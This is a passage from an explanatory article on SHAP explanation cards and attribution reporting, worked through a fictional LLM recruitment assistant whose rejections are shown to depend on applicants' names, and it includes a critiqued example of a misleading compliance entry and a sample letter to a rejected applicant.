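Both conclusions can be wrong. In a random forest, which averages many decision trees, patients of about the same age had SHAP values for age with opposite signs. In another model, the SHAP values for age rose with age among similar patients, but the patient's predicted risk fell when the researchers increased only the age. Changing the age can also change the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, which a chart for age doesn't show.

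The card therefore includes an error envelope, which the provider calculates as follows:

1. Find the 50 patients most similar to this one and plot their SHAP values for age.
2. For each of them, vary the age, keep everything else fixed, and record how the prediction changes.
3. Draw each of these curves through that patient's point on the plot.
4. Mark the highest and lowest values of the curves at each age with dotted lines.

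If the dotted lines are close together, the plot is a fair guide to how the prediction changes with age. If they are far apart, the doctor shouldn't use the plot for this. This is a good test because it compares the plot with the model's actual predictions.

The group of similar patients can still be very broad. In the sample card, ages range from 29 to 62 and cholesterol from 157 to 325 mg/dl. A doctor would hardly call all these patients similar, so the ranges belong on the card.

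Günther and colleagues also prove that SHAP values become informative, in the technical sense of their 2025 paper, if the provider guarantees that they vary little enough among similar patients. But this guarantee can be very weak. Suppose the model gives a patient a 70% risk, and the provider guarantees that the SHAP values of similar patients differ from this patient's by no more than 0.69 in total. Under the theorem, the SHAP values are then informative, although the guarantee shows only that similar patients have a risk of at least 1%. The size of the guaranteed limit therefore matters more than whether the theorem applies.

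A second theorem shows that if each SHAP value varies little once its own feature is fixed, a sum of separate effects, one per feature, predicts the model's output well. The worst-case error grows with the number of features. With ten features, a typical variation of 0.01 in each SHAP value allows a typical error of up to 0.1 in the sum.

The researchers argue that a provider could use explanation cards to help meet Article 13, and that a deployer could draw on them for an Article 86 explanation. This is plausible because the cards state an explanation's limits as well as its content. But the European standards organisations are still writing the technical standards that most providers will follow, so nobody knows whether such cards will be acceptable under them.

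The rules would probably apply to the heart-disease example later than to the recruitment assistant, from August 2028, because software for diagnosing patients normally counts as a medical device. Article 86 covers only Annex III systems, so it probably wouldn't give the patient a right to an explanation.

The cards work only with tables of data, and the researchers haven't tested them on readers. They concede that the SHAP card is fairly technical. A company could borrow the idea for text by reporting the smallest and largest effect of adding each part of the prompt:

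| Part | Attribution | Smallest effect | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.133 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Career gap | 0.333 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Job requirements | 0.133 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The name and the job requirements have the same attribution but different ranges. If the analyst estimates the scores by sampling replies, random error will tend to widen these ranges, so the report should also give the number of replies sampled.

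### A report entry for the recruitment assistant

A good entry lets another analyst repeat the work and makes clear which conclusions it supports. The assistant in the example below is fictional, as are its version number and test results. The margins are 95% intervals from the error-bar formula for sampled verdicts.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Did the applicant's name affect the assistant's rejection of this application? |
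| Model | Recruitment assistant 2.3 with a fixed version of its LLM. All runs took place on 14 September 2026 at the default settings. |
| Prompt | Full text in the appendix. No text stayed in place in every version. |
| Output score | Probability of "not recommended", estimated from the share of replies with that verdict |
| Parts | Name (N), career gap (G) and job requirements (J), chosen before the first run |
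| Removal rule | Deletion. A second analysis replaced the name with names from group B. |
| Draws | 100 replies for each of the 8 coalitions, in shuffled order, with one average per coalition |
| Coalition scores | None 0.10, N 0.10, G 0.30, J 0.20, NG 0.50, NJ 0.20, GJ 0.40, NGJ 0.70 |
| Attributions | Name 0.133, career gap 0.333, job requirements 0.133, each ± 0.06. The gap ranks first and the other two tie. |
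| Effect of removing one part | Name 0.30 ± 0.13, career gap 0.50 ± 0.12, job requirements 0.20 ± 0.13 |
| Tests passed | A planted cue ranked first in 95 of 100 prompts. Replacing the name gave the same attribution as deleting it, within the margin. Three paraphrases changed the attributions no more than reruns did. |
| Test failed | The effects of removing one part add up to 1.00 instead of 0.60, so the parts interact. |
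| Permitted conclusions | The name made this version of the assistant more likely to reject this application. The effect was larger when the career gap was present. |
| Excluded conclusions | How often the assistant rejects people because of their names, whether people with career gaps do worse at the job, and how any other version would behave |
| Other evidence | In a name-swapping test on 2,000 applications, group A names raised the rejection rate by 30 ± 7 percentage points for people with a career gap and by 0 ± 3 for the rest. |
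| Decision | Not approved for rejecting applicants |

The coalition scores are the most useful row. If the prompt is long, the company can attach them as a file. The entry should also include the failed test, to warn readers not to treat the name's attribution of 0.133 as the effect of removing the name.

The entry needs an update whenever the company changes the LLM or the prompt.

### A misleading entry from the same numbers

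A company that wanted approval could write a much more reassuring entry about the same assistant using only correct figures, as in the left-hand column below. The third statement assumes that all 2,000 applicants had group A names.

| Statement in the misleading entry | Fault |
|---|---|
| "Work-related factors account for 78% of the attributions." | The career gap and the job requirements do get 78% of the total, but removing the name still lowers the probability of rejection by 30 percentage points. |
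| "Tested by itself, the name had no effect." | The analyst tested the name without the career gap, and the harm occurs when both are present. |
| "The name's average importance across 2,000 applications was only 0.027." | The average includes 1,600 people without a career gap, whose names had no effect. It hides a large effect on the other 400. |
| "For 80% of applicants, the name made no difference." | The statement leaves out the 20% for whom it made a large difference. |
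| "The attributions add up exactly, which confirms that the explanation is accurate." | The calculation makes them add up even if the scores are badly wrong. |
| "The SHAP analysis shows that the assistant meets the EU AI Act's transparency requirements." | The Act doesn't name SHAP, and a chart of one rejection can't show that a company has met its legal duties. |

The entry also leaves out the model version, the removal rule, the number of replies and the margins of error. It presents the results selectively, and a reviewer who has only the entry would have trouble noticing because its arithmetic is correct. With the eight coalition scores, the reviewer could see within a minute that the name raises the probability of rejection from 0.40 to 0.70.

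### Explaining the decision to the applicant

A rejected applicant has little use for coalition scores. If a recruiter agreed with the assistant's recommendation, the company could write:

> An AI system read your application and recommended rejecting it, and a recruiter agreed. The main factor in the system's recommendation was the two-year gap in your career. We also found in tests that your name made the system more likely to recommend rejecting you. This should not have happened. A different recruiter will now review your application without the system.

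Few companies would want to send this letter. But if the company mentioned only the career gap, the applicant would get a plausible explanation that left out one of the main factors in the decision.
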